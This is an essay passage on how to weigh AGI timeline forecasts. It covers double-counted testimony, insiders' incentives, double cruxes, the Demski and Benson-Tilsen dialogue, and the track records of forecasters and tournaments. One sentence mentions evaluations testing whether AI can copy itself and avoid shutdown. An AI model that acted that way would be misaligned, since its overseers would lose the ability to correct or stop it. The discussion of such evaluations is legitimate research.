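Suppose Ivan and Julia do have independent evidence, and Julia talks to Ivan before she talks to Kofi. She correctly moves from 25% to 50% and tells Kofi 50%, while Ivan tells him 25%. If Kofi takes these as two independent impressions, he will multiply his odds by 9 for Julia and by 3 for Ivan, and end up at 75%. That is too high, because he has counted Ivan's evidence twice. If Julia had told him her independent impression of 25%, he would have correctly reached 50%.

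Greenblatt tries to avoid cascades by usually stating probabilities somewhat closer to the view he would hold without deferring to others. Commenting on Ord's essay about broad timelines, he gave roughly a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated in under two and a half years, and a 50% chance that it would be in under five. He said that taking full account of other people's views would make his timeline a bit wider and its median a bit later, but would also raise his probability on very short timelines. He added that he couldn't fully separate his own view from the deferring one because he had formed his views by talking to a wide range of people.

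Someone who will act on a single forecast should not use an independent impression. Julia should use 50% for her own plans, and so should a friend who relies only on her forecast. She should therefore give both numbers when she can: "I'd say 25% from what I've seen myself, and 50% after talking to Ivan." This takes one sentence and reveals nothing about her evidence.

### Reasons held back on purpose

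Some forecasters, like Nathan Helm-Burger in Sotala's thread, withhold some of their reasons. The LessWrong essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* also leaves out some specifics. People usually withhold such details because they think sharing them could help developers build AGI faster.

This is a respectable motive, but secrecy also protects the idea from criticism. If an idea is published and doesn't work, someone else will often explain why. The inventor of a secret idea has to find the flaw alone or with a few friends, and most ideas that excite their inventors fail. Suppose one in twenty ideas that look to their inventor like a route to AGI would work. Then a listener who knows only that someone has such an idea should think it will probably fail, however honest and intelligent that person is.

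The idea also has to reach someone who can use it. A person without a large data centre can't build AGI in 2027, so a secret idea supports that date only if a well-funded company will discover it too, or already has. But the more likely this is, the less keeping the idea secret protects anyone. Secrecy may still be justified, because publishing could bring AGI forward by some months or help a less careful company catch up. Even so, a forecaster who says "I can't tell you, but it's the reason I expect AGI in 2027" should be able to say why they expect others to find it in time.

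### Insiders with something to sell

Leaders of AI companies know about unreleased models and internal experiments, and they often sound confident. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the same month that he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities were two or three years away. But their companies raise money from investors who hope AGI will be very profitable.

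Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports on research sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% when drug companies were the sponsors. Some of this difference may be because companies sponsor research on their most promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to make most readers wary of company-sponsored research.

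An interest like this makes testimony weaker evidence, even when the speaker is well informed, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose a chief executive would say that AGI is close 90% of the time if it is, and 60% of the time if it isn't. The statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would move Kofi from 10% to about 14%. If someone with the same information but no such interest would say it 60% of the time if AGI is close and 10% of the time if it isn't, their statement would move Kofi from 10% to 40%.

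Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative. The same chief executive would say that AGI wasn't close 10% of the time if it was close and 40% of the time if it wasn't. If they did say so, Kofi's probability that AGI is close should fall from 10% to about 3%.

Internal data can be more useful than the leaders' dates, but it should be discounted in the same way. Anthropic's staff estimate the speed-up in their coding at about four times. They know their own work, but they have a stake in the company and may overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR's estimate that the company's overall pace had roughly doubled doesn't contradict theirs, because coding is only part of research. It deserves more trust because outsiders produced it, even though they had to rely on the company's records. The data from OpenAI and Google that Naam cites point the other way, and those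 figures are hard to dismiss as marketing because companies have little reason to understate what their products can do.

Even honest insiders know much more about how fast AI is improving than about how far it has to go. In autumn 2024, for example, Hassabis said that AGI could come in as little as ten years. By January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away, by that December he was saying five to ten, and he now says 2028 or 2029. He may have used slightly different definitions, and he surely learned things in between. But he had excellent inside information throughout, and his estimate still didn't stay steady for even a year, so a listener who had adopted any one of those dates as the insider's view would soon have been out of date.

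Independent forecasters have interests too. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to attract funding. Novices will struggle to detect this, or to judge whether rival experts outside the field are right when they allege it. AI safety organisations are likely to receive more money and attention if people think AGI is near. This is a reason to discount their forecasts a little, but probably less than those of a company whose value depends on the same belief.

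### Partial disclosure, trusted readers and sealed predictions

Forecasters with a good reason for secrecy can still do more than state a number. The easiest option is to disclose part of their case and say how much the rest affects their estimate. Clara told her readers that her secret technical idea changed her estimate by at most five percentage points, so they could ignore it and still understand nearly all of her forecast. If she had said it took her from 15% to 50%, they would have known she was asking them to trust her on almost everything. Partial disclosure depends on the forecaster being honest and knowing what changed their estimate.

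The forecaster can reduce that dependence by showing the secret reasons to a trusted reader, who then tells the public how strong they are. METR did this for Anthropic's redacted evidence. The reader has to understand the subject, and the forecaster shouldn't pick someone because they are likely to agree. It also helps if the reader recorded their own credence beforehand, because the public learns much more from "I was at 15% before I read it and I'm at 30% now" than from "I found it persuasive". Outsiders still have to trust the reader, but they can apply Goldman's tests to that person. Several readers with different starting views would be better than one.

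The forecaster could also publish a *sealed prediction*, which other people can't read yet but can later verify. This uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but in practice nobody can work backwards from the code or find a different text that produces it. A forecaster could do the following:

1. Write down the secret reason and something it predicts, such as "by the end of 2027, at least two leading companies will be using this training method".
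2. Add a long string of random characters, so that nobody can discover the text by guessing likely sentences.
3. Publish the code, along with a date for revealing the text.
4. Publish the text and the random characters on that date, so that anyone can check that they produce the same code.

If a sealed prediction comes true, the forecaster can open it to show that they had the idea in advance, without having given it to developers in the meantime. But a forecaster could cheat by sealing many predictions and revealing only the successful ones. With three yes-or-no questions, for example, they could seal all eight combinations of answers and later open only the right one. Forecasters should therefore say how many predictions they have sealed and commit to opening all of them.

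Sealing a prediction doesn't improve the reasons behind it, and it doesn't help listeners much until they can read the text. A student who has to decide this year whether to leave university learns almost nothing from a prediction sealed until the end of 2027, except that the forecaster was willing to risk being wrong in public.

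## Finding what a disagreement turns on

A listener may not need a forecaster's full reasoning to learn why their timelines differ, because the two can look for just the few claims that produce the difference. If Farid already accepts eight of Elena's ten considerations, they can skip those and discuss the other two.

### Cruxes

If changing your mind about a claim would also change your mind about the conclusion, that claim is a *crux*. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, built a procedure called *double crux* around this idea. Two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for another claim, B, that they disagree about. B is a double crux if each of them would change their mind about A after changing their mind about B.

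CFAR's example is a dispute about school uniforms. One person supports uniforms because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks they don't. If each would switch sides if they learned they were wrong about this, the two can stop arguing about uniforms in general and look for evidence about how pupils judge each other.

The procedure has five steps:

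1. Find a disagreement, which can just be two different credences in the same claim.
2. Make it specific by defining the terms and choosing test cases.
3. Look for cruxes, first separately and then together.
4. Imagine B turning out each way, and check that you really would change your mind.
5. Repeat, starting from B if necessary, until you reach something you can look up or test.

Step 4 guards against the problem Kulveit described, where someone sincerely offers an argument that their view doesn't depend on. CFAR admits it hasn't worked out how people find cruxes in step 3. Its evidence for the method is its own experience, not a controlled test.

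Timelines rarely have a crux in this strict sense. Elena's credence falls only from 60% to 54% if she loses one consideration, so no single one would change her mind. CFAR's advice to someone with eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough, is to say so and carry on. It also helps to ask how far a claim would move each person, using this rule:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not-B) × P(A given not-B)

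Suppose Omar puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 60% and Petra puts it at 15%. Let B be the claim that by the end of 2028, AI will regularly produce original research ideas that experts value.

| | Omar | Petra |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B is true | 85% | 15% |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 if B is true | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 if B is false | 5% | 5% |
| Overall chance of AGI by 2030 | 60% | 15% |

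Omar and Petra disagree only about B, so once they know whether B is true, they will both put the probability of AGI at either 70% or 5%.

Now take the claim that AI companies will double their spending on chips by 2028. Omar and Petra both think this is 50% likely. Omar would go up to 90% if it happened and down to 30% if it didn't, while Petra would go up to 25% or down to 5%. The claim matters a lot to Omar's forecast, but learning the answer would leave them either 65 or 25 points apart. These average 45 points, the same as the gap they have now. So asking "what matters most to your forecast?" can lead people to the wrong claim. They need one that matters to the forecast and that they disagree about the probability of.

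### Demski and Benson-Tilsen

In 2025 AI safety researcher Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tried to work out why their timelines were so far apart, in a long written exchange published as *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski gave roughly a 50% chance that a general AI able to keep improving itself rapidly would exist by 2029 (elsewhere they discuss his figure as 60% by 2030). Benson-Tilsen gave about 1% or less, so Demski's odds were about a hundred times higher.

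Benson-Tilsen and Demski had trouble with step 2 of the double crux procedure. Benson-Tilsen defines AGI in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* as something that has very large effects on the world in the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out. Demski wanted to call existing AI "AGI" and keep "superintelligence" for the dangerous kind. Benson-Tilsen objected that half of their dispute was about whether existing AI was generally intelligent. Demski kept using "superintelligence" but warned that swapping one term for the other wasn't entirely safe.

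Demski also admitted that for several years his timeline had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after he talked to Daniel Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. He hoped the exchange would show whether he could defend his current view or would drift again.

This admission is a reason not to give much weight to any one of his numbers. If his dates reliably get later when he talks to one friend and earlier when he talks to another, he should probably settle on a date in between and change it less after each conversation.

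### An argument with a missing step

Benson-Tilsen had often asked people with short timelines to spell out their reasoning, mostly without success, so he wrote down what he thought they were trying to say:

1. AI can now do many tasks that it couldn't do before.
2. AI may still do much worse on truly novel or creative tasks.
3. But current research will very soon produce AI that succeeds on those too, because the trend in step 1 will continue.

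He objected that step 3 relies on an induction nobody had stated or defended. Progress on familiar tasks shows little about novel ones unless something connects the two, and he suggested several possible connections. AI's successes might have been getting steadily more creative. AI might not need to be creative if it can help human researchers invent creative AI within a couple of years. Or existing AI might already be fully creative, in which case step 2 is false. Each possibility calls for different evidence, so a forecaster who chose one would have made the crux much easier to find.

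Demski's first argument came from comparing language models to students. He put GPT-1 (2018) roughly at elementary-school level in writing, GPT-2 at middle-school level, GPT-3 at high-school level, GPT-4 at undergraduate level, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (2024) at graduate level. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level.

Benson-Tilsen replied that it wouldn't be a coincidence, because these models learned mostly from text people had written. A system that learns by imitating people could easily stop improving at about human level. Demski agreed that this invalidated his argument as he had written it.

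But his probability didn't fall when he withdrew the argument, and later in the dialogue he said a graph making much the same comparison still felt roughly sensible to him. So either the argument wasn't a crux for him, or he was slow to let go of it.

### Ceilings, data and research help

Demski argued instead that AI companies change their methods when the old ones stop working. A model that only imitates text can't do much better than the people who wrote that text. In 2022 OpenAI began training its chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024 it began training on problems that a computer can mark, which removes human judgement from those tasks. These were two major changes in about two years, and Demski expected more.

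Demski also argued that AI's apparent defects might not be fundamental. A common complaint is that language models need far more text than a child does. Demski once thought this showed a basic limit, but changed his mind after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes over the data, such models have matched GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski replied that his earlier view had ruled out even GPT-2's level, and that the teams had small budgets. The BabyLM results are a good reason to drop the claim of a basic limit, but weak evidence that anyone will match the best models with so little data by 2029.

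Demski's other main argument was that AI could speed up research without being very creative, by taking over the laborious parts and leaving people more time to think. Benson-Tilsen accepted that this would help, but doubted it would make research towards AGI much more than twice as fast. He thought the ideas still needed were of a kind that most researchers never have and a genius has a few times in a lifetime, so more time to think wouldn't produce proportionally more of them. He also thought AI companies were mostly doing research that wouldn't lead to AGI, even if they did it three times as fast. Demski answered that some fields advance through many small improvements, and that AI research is well suited to this because people can quickly test whether an idea works.

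### Whack-a-mole

At an earlier live debate between the two, whenever Benson-Tilsen named something AI couldn't do, Demski suggested a way round it. An audience member, Mateusz Bagiński, compared this to playing whack-a-mole, and thought Demski should infer that AI also had shortcomings nobody had named yet. People worried about AI often use the same reasoning against those who propose a separate fix for each danger.

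Demski replied that the two cases differ because the first danger that people fail to fix might kill everyone, while researchers who fail to improve AI can try again. He also said researchers didn't have to solve every problem themselves, because AI could take over the work once it was good enough at research.

Bagiński answered in the comments that unlimited retries don't help much when there is a deadline. Researchers might well fix every shortcoming one by one with enough time, but Demski was claiming at least a 60% chance by 2030. If the shortcomings have a common cause, fixing them separately may take much longer. Demski said that AI helps with the work more each time it improves, so the process could speed up even if nobody finds the common cause until late.

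Bagiński seems to have the stronger argument here. Retries make it more likely that researchers will eventually succeed, but the disagreement was about when. Demski's point about AI taking over the research does concern timing, but it depends on how much an uncreative AI can speed up the search for new ideas, which they had already disagreed about.

### Where the dialogue ended

About halfway through, Benson-Tilsen asked in frustration, "What do you think you see?" Demski found this unhelpful. He compared it to two people squinting at a distant object, where the one who sees a truck asks the one who sees a grain silo what he thinks he sees. Demski thought it would be better to ask what colour the silo is, or to point out the wheels. Benson-Tilsen then said he would have preferred Demski to give three broad claims. Benson-Tilsen would choose one for Demski to expand by a single level of detail,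 and they would continue until they reached a crux. This method doesn't require anyone to summarise a whole view, but they didn't carry it through.

Demski said one likely double crux was whether "the important stuff" is adequately represented in the models companies could soon build and the data they could soon train them on. Benson-Tilsen thought it wasn't, because people don't write down most of their thinking. Mathematicians, for example, publish proofs but omit the false starts and the ideas they quickly dropped. Demski accepted that writing leaves out a lot, but expected more of the same kind of progress to overcome the problem.

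This meets CFAR's definition fairly well, but it didn't give them anything to test. When Demski asked for concrete predictions, Benson-Tilsen said that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. He didn't think benchmarks could settle the matter, because they mostly consist of short, similar tasks with clear right answers.

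Demski changed his estimate near the end, while writing out what he expected over the next few years. He noticed that major changes in training methods had been arriving only about once every two years. So there would probably be only one or two more before AI became a big help with research, unless greater computing power was enough by itself. He had already said he would give superintelligence by 2030 no more than a 10% chance if larger training runs were the only change, and he expected funding for ever-larger runs to start running out around 2028. He wasn't sure one or two changes would be enough, so he lowered his estimate from 50% to about 30%.

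Benson-Tilsen still said he couldn't explain how anyone got to 30%, at least not in terms Demski would accept. He thought a forecast of a few years needed evidence both that AGI was close and that companies were making the right kind of progress, and he had heard little evidence of either. In his closing remarks, Demski defended the 30% by describing a 2027 in which AI makes programming almost effortless. Researchers could then try every idea people have already had about intelligence. A professor's plan that would once have taken students 30 years might take a few weeks.

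Demski's odds had gone from about 100 times Benson-Tilsen's to about 40 times, while Benson-Tilsen reported no change. Given Demski's admission at the start, some of the change may have come from spending weeks writing to Benson-Tilsen, and a few conversations with Kokotajlo might have reversed it. But Demski also gave a specific reason for it, so readers who think that AI companies change their methods more often than every two years, or that one more change would be enough, can see where they disagree with him.

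### Different sceptics, different cruxes

In the comments on the dialogue, Cole Wyeth agreed that confidence in short timelines was unjustified, but thought Benson-Tilsen had focused on the wrong weakness. Wyeth's crux was agency, the ability to get things done over many steps. He pointed out that in 2025 Claude had made terrible decisions when running a vending machine business, and said that competent agentic behaviour would raise his probability of short timelines to at least 75%. When another commenter pressed him to say what would count, he said he would change his mind if AI's time horizon on realistic software tasks passed 8–16 hours.

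This is a much more usable crux than "the important stuff", because someone can measure it. Less than a year later, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of that range, at a 50% success rate. Whether that met Wyeth's condition is still arguable, because he hadn't named a success rate and could reasonably say that METR's tasks are tidier than the "realistic" ones he had in mind. If he had named a test and a success rate, readers could tell.

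Benson-Tilsen told Wyeth that he wouldn't be very surprised to see AI managing vending machines soon, and that he didn't consider agency a strong sign that AGI was near. So evidence that should change Wyeth's view a lot would barely affect Benson-Tilsen's, although they had been on the same side of the argument. A forecaster who wants to convince sceptics needs to ask each one what would change their mind.

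*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* traces another disagreement to its assumptions. Matthew Barnett of Epoch, on the more aggressive side, cited AI's rapid progress. His median estimate was that AI would push economic growth above 5% in about 10–15 years, which Demski would hardly have called short. The more cautious side held that agency, common sense and everyday physical tasks are harder for AI than mathematics or programming, partly because evolution may have needed a long time to produce them. If that is right, rapid progress in programming is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do the rest. Omar and Petra could probably agree on every programming benchmark and still have timelines decades apart if they disagreed about this.

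### A tournament designed to produce agreement

Two people who publish a long argument aren't a good sample for judging how well discussion works. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried discussion on a larger scale, though it asked mainly about the danger from AI rather than when it will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament in 2022 in which 169 people forecast the chance of various catastrophes. About half were experts on those risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. They went through four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so participants had a reason to share what they knew. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The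 Extinction Tournament* that the teams competed for money, and that the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good shared estimates, but the two groups didn't converge.

The organisers couldn't pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100 soon enough to motivate them, so the incentives were weakest on the questions where people disagreed most. But some of the shorter-term questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of them by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

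AI was an exception to this tie. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament, both groups underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks, and superforecasters underestimated it more:

| Benchmark | Experts' probability for the actual result | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
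|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 17, but that is too high, because the same improvements in language models raised all three scores. The results are still a good reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the next few years of AI progress. They are much weaker evidence on whether AI will kill everyone by 2100.

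### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a smaller group for eight weeks in spring 2023 to find out where the disagreement about AI came from. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the project, in which people who disagreed investigated the question together. The institute recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

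Neither group moved far towards the other:

| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

The institute doubts that misunderstanding explains this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed an important omission in the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position. It left out the first point in the worried group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely.

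The participants' main job was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. For each candidate, they estimated how likely a yes was and how much either answer would change their minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take such a demonstration seriously. If nobody had found such abilities by 2030, the concerned group would worry less.

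Even so, the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap, on average. For the median pair, that meant 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The groups also tended to have different cruxes. The worried experts' top questions concerned research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and AI seeking power. Answering one group's top questions would often have changed the other group's views very little.

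The institute suggests that deeper assumptions lay behind this. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more. One reader thought this difference might come from the positions themselves, since people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while people who expect continuity can point to the past. Another argued that if a long argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. This is less convincing because the superforecasters did worse than the experts at predicting results on the AI benchmarks.

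The project had only 22 participants, whom the institute recruited because they disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show how often ordinary disagreements persist after discussion. The institute later published the study in a journal as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Researchers in other fields have had somewhat more success. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Several of those who said it was complicated had learned when each side's theory applied. However, these scholars could run experiments together, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

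### From AI risk to timelines

The 5% figure probably understates how much a good question could help resolve a dispute about timelines. The participants were trying to learn about 2100 from events before 2030, and their forecasts also depended on AI's goals, whether it could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Someone forecasting whether AGI will arrive by 2030 can ignore most of those questions, and an observation in 2028 would come near the end of the forecast period. The institute found that progress in many AI abilities was a weak crux for disagreements about how dangerous AI is, but it could easily be a strong one for disagreements about when AGI will arrive. Nobody seems to have measured cruxes for timelines in the same way.

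Timelines did account for part of the disagreement, but the size of the gap depended on the milestone. Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried experts. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But when it asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics said that physical abilities would matter a lot too, or that many tasks would still require people. The institute hasn't fully explained the gap. Two forecasters who agree about "AGI this century" should therefore check whether they also agree about what happens next.

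Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. This can be sensible, but if most of a community is waiting for the others to change their minds first, everyone's credence can stay the same long after the evidence has changed. Peer opinion is also a poor crux for two people trying to resolve a disagreement, because it gives them nothing about AI to investigate. Someone who lists it as their top crux could ask what evidence would change those peers' minds, and use that instead.

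## Track records and bets in place of arguments

When two forecasters can't find a crux, or won't give their reasons, a listener can look at how their earlier predictions turned out. Goldman thought this might be the best evidence a novice has. But no prediction of when AGI will arrive has yet come true, so every forecaster's record consists of predictions about other things.

### How much a good record proves

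Suppose Quinn and Rosa each gave probabilities for the same ten events. Quinn said 80% for every one, Rosa said 50%, and eight of them happened. If the events were independent, this is how likely that exact pattern of hits and misses was by each forecaster's numbers:

Quinn: 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067

Rosa: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

The result favours Quinn by a factor of about 7. But suppose the events were ten benchmark results that all depended on whether one trend continued, and it did. Most of them then happened together, so the ten are little more evidence than a single success. Quinn gave that success a probability of 80% and Rosa gave it 50%, so the factor is only 1.6.

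The factor also depends on the rival's forecasts. If Rosa had said 70% for each event, the factor in Quinn's favour would have been about 1.3, even with ten independent events. A forecaster's record can therefore look excellent but give little reason to prefer them to other well-informed people.

Suppose Quinn gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and Rosa gives it 10%. Weighting them equally gives 35%. Weighting them 7 to 1 in Quinn's favour gives 54%, and 1.6 to 1 gives 41%. Both unequal weightings depend on the assumption that whoever did better on the ten events will also do better on AGI, and Hana's benchmark predictions gave us reason to doubt that.

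### Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021

The best-known track record among people with short timelines is Daniel Kokotajlo's. In *What 2026 looks like*, written before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo (2021) described each year from 2022 to 2026 as realistically as he could. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) found his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

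*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the first three years one prediction at a time:

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The post's own bottom row has an arithmetic slip, so these totals come from adding up the years.)

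Kokotajlo got 78% of his predictions for 2022 fully right and 44% of those for 2024. There were too few predictions for the exact percentages to mean much, but it is unsurprising that he was less accurate about the later year.

This record is impressive, but it is hard to say how impressive. He wrote a story, not a list of probabilities, so nobody can compare him with a rival as precisely as they can compare Quinn with Rosa. One reader wondered whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found his forecast fairly standard. If so, his record is good evidence for listening to that group, but weaker evidence for preferring him to its other members. There is also a selection effect, since people remember this essay partly because it turned out well.

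The essay stops before AGI, so it shows that he could foresee the effects of steadily improving AI, but not whether he can predict when AI will be good enough to replace researchers. He had promised a sequel about 2027 and later, but couldn't speculate freely in public while working at OpenAI. After leaving in 2024, he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, as Astral Codex Ten recounts.

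### Grading *AI 2027*

The sequel, *AI 2027*, does go as far as AGI, and its authors have started to grade it. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story. These were some of the results:

| | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
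| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The graders got 65% by averaging the results within each category and then across categories. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, which the graders considered less informative than what AI can do. Averaging by category seems reasonable, and it lowered their own score.

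They had more trouble with time horizons. AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they originally published, which contained an error. A reader who relied on that graph can reasonably use the lower figure.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research also scored badly. In a reply to readers, the group explained that it had set the early-2025 level too high, before a METR study suggested that AI was helping programmers much less than people thought. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so AI had made progress on this measure too, but from a lower starting point.

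In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the overall pace to roughly 70–90%. Part of the increase came from dropping some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. The story's predictions for mid-2026 were proving less accurate than those for the months before. For example, China hadn't merged its AI projects as the story predicted.

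In the story, automating coding takes about 21 months, from spring 2025 to the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace it would take 32 months, until the end of 2027. It would take 28 months at 75% and 35 at 60%. Superintelligence follows within a year in the story, so at 65% of the pace it would arrive in mid-2029. When the forecasters also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the whole period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

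This method assumes that the story is right except for its speed. Grading the 2025 predictions can show whether revenue and coding ability grew roughly as expected, but it can't show whether automated coding leads to superintelligence in a year or two, or at all. Kokotajlo gave the grading little weight in August, when it brought his forecast for the automated coder forward by only one month.

Grading a sceptic's scenario from the same month would also help. If progress had been 75% as fast as *AI 2027* described and twice as fast as the sceptic described, *AI 2027* would have been too fast but closer to the truth. A listener would learn much more from that comparison than from the 75% figure alone.

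### Experts who expected too little

Other forecasters' track records also matter, because a listener who distrusts Kokotajlo has to rely on someone else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks. This counts against the idea that cautious forecasters are the safe ones to rely on.

Forecasters haven't always erred in that direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses AI Digest's survey of predictions for 2025. Respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%, according to the AI Futures Project. But the AI companies' combined revenue was about twice what respondents had predicted.

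The experts' forecasting misses in 2022 are a reason to move their AGI dates earlier, but they don't show by how much. Someone can be badly surprised by a maths score and still be right about how much work then remains before AGI.

The same problem affects *Situational Awareness*, the Aschenbrenner essay that Sotala thought came closest to an argument. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marks as wrong Aschenbrenner's claim that secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead, but it marks AGI by 2027 as open. The listener most wants to know about AGI by 2027, and the scorecard can't help with that yet.

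### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

A bad record can mislead in the same ways as a good one. In 2022, Ben Garfinkel worried that people were giving too much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that AI would almost certainly kill everyone soon. He listed several of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions that had failed or seemed overconfident. The most striking came from Yudkowsky's late teens and early twenties, when, according to Garfinkel, he decided nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel also thought that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky had been much too sure that AI would improve itself very suddenly. He concluded that people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger more than those of other established researchers.

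Critics objected that anyone could make such a list about any prominent thinker. Garfinkel had called his examples cherry-picked, and he later conceded that he should have explained that he mostly chose the ones that came to mind, and that he might have been wrong to include one of them. But he stood by his view that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He didn't accept that the nanotechnology episode was just youthful foolishness, because it closely resembles what Yudkowsky now predicts about AI.

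One critic argued that mixed track records are normal for people who work on new questions, and that Garfinkel's method favours people who never say anything bold. He suggested assuming that Yudkowsky is overconfident by a factor of about two, but still giving his view of the world a lot of weight. He thought deference was mainly useful for finding out which ideas to take seriously. Someone else replied that the exact probability can matter enormously. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic loses nearly all its value, but if the chance is 50%, it loses only half.

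Both have a point, but Garfinkel's criticism matters more here because someone who wants to know when AGI will arrive needs the probability. His criticism is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but not a reason to think AGI is far away, since a mistake about nanotechnology isn't evidence about how fast AI is improving.

Forecasters can prevent cherry-picking by fixing their list of predictions in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this with ten predictions, two in each of five areas such as mathematics and video. In each area, the author gave AI about an 80% chance of managing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If it manages all ten, the author was too cautious, and if it manages none, the author expected too much.

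### Barnett's bet

Some people would rather see forecasters bet money than publish a scorecard. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu read a post that gave AI a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years, which they thought was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen. They offered even odds for the period to January 2026. For the period to January 2030, the other side had to risk $3 for every $1 it could win.

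Later that year, Barnett went back over the list and decided that nearly all of it had been a mistake:

| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years |
| A company spends $1 billion, or 10³⁰ operations, on training one model | This would happen if the existing trend continued |
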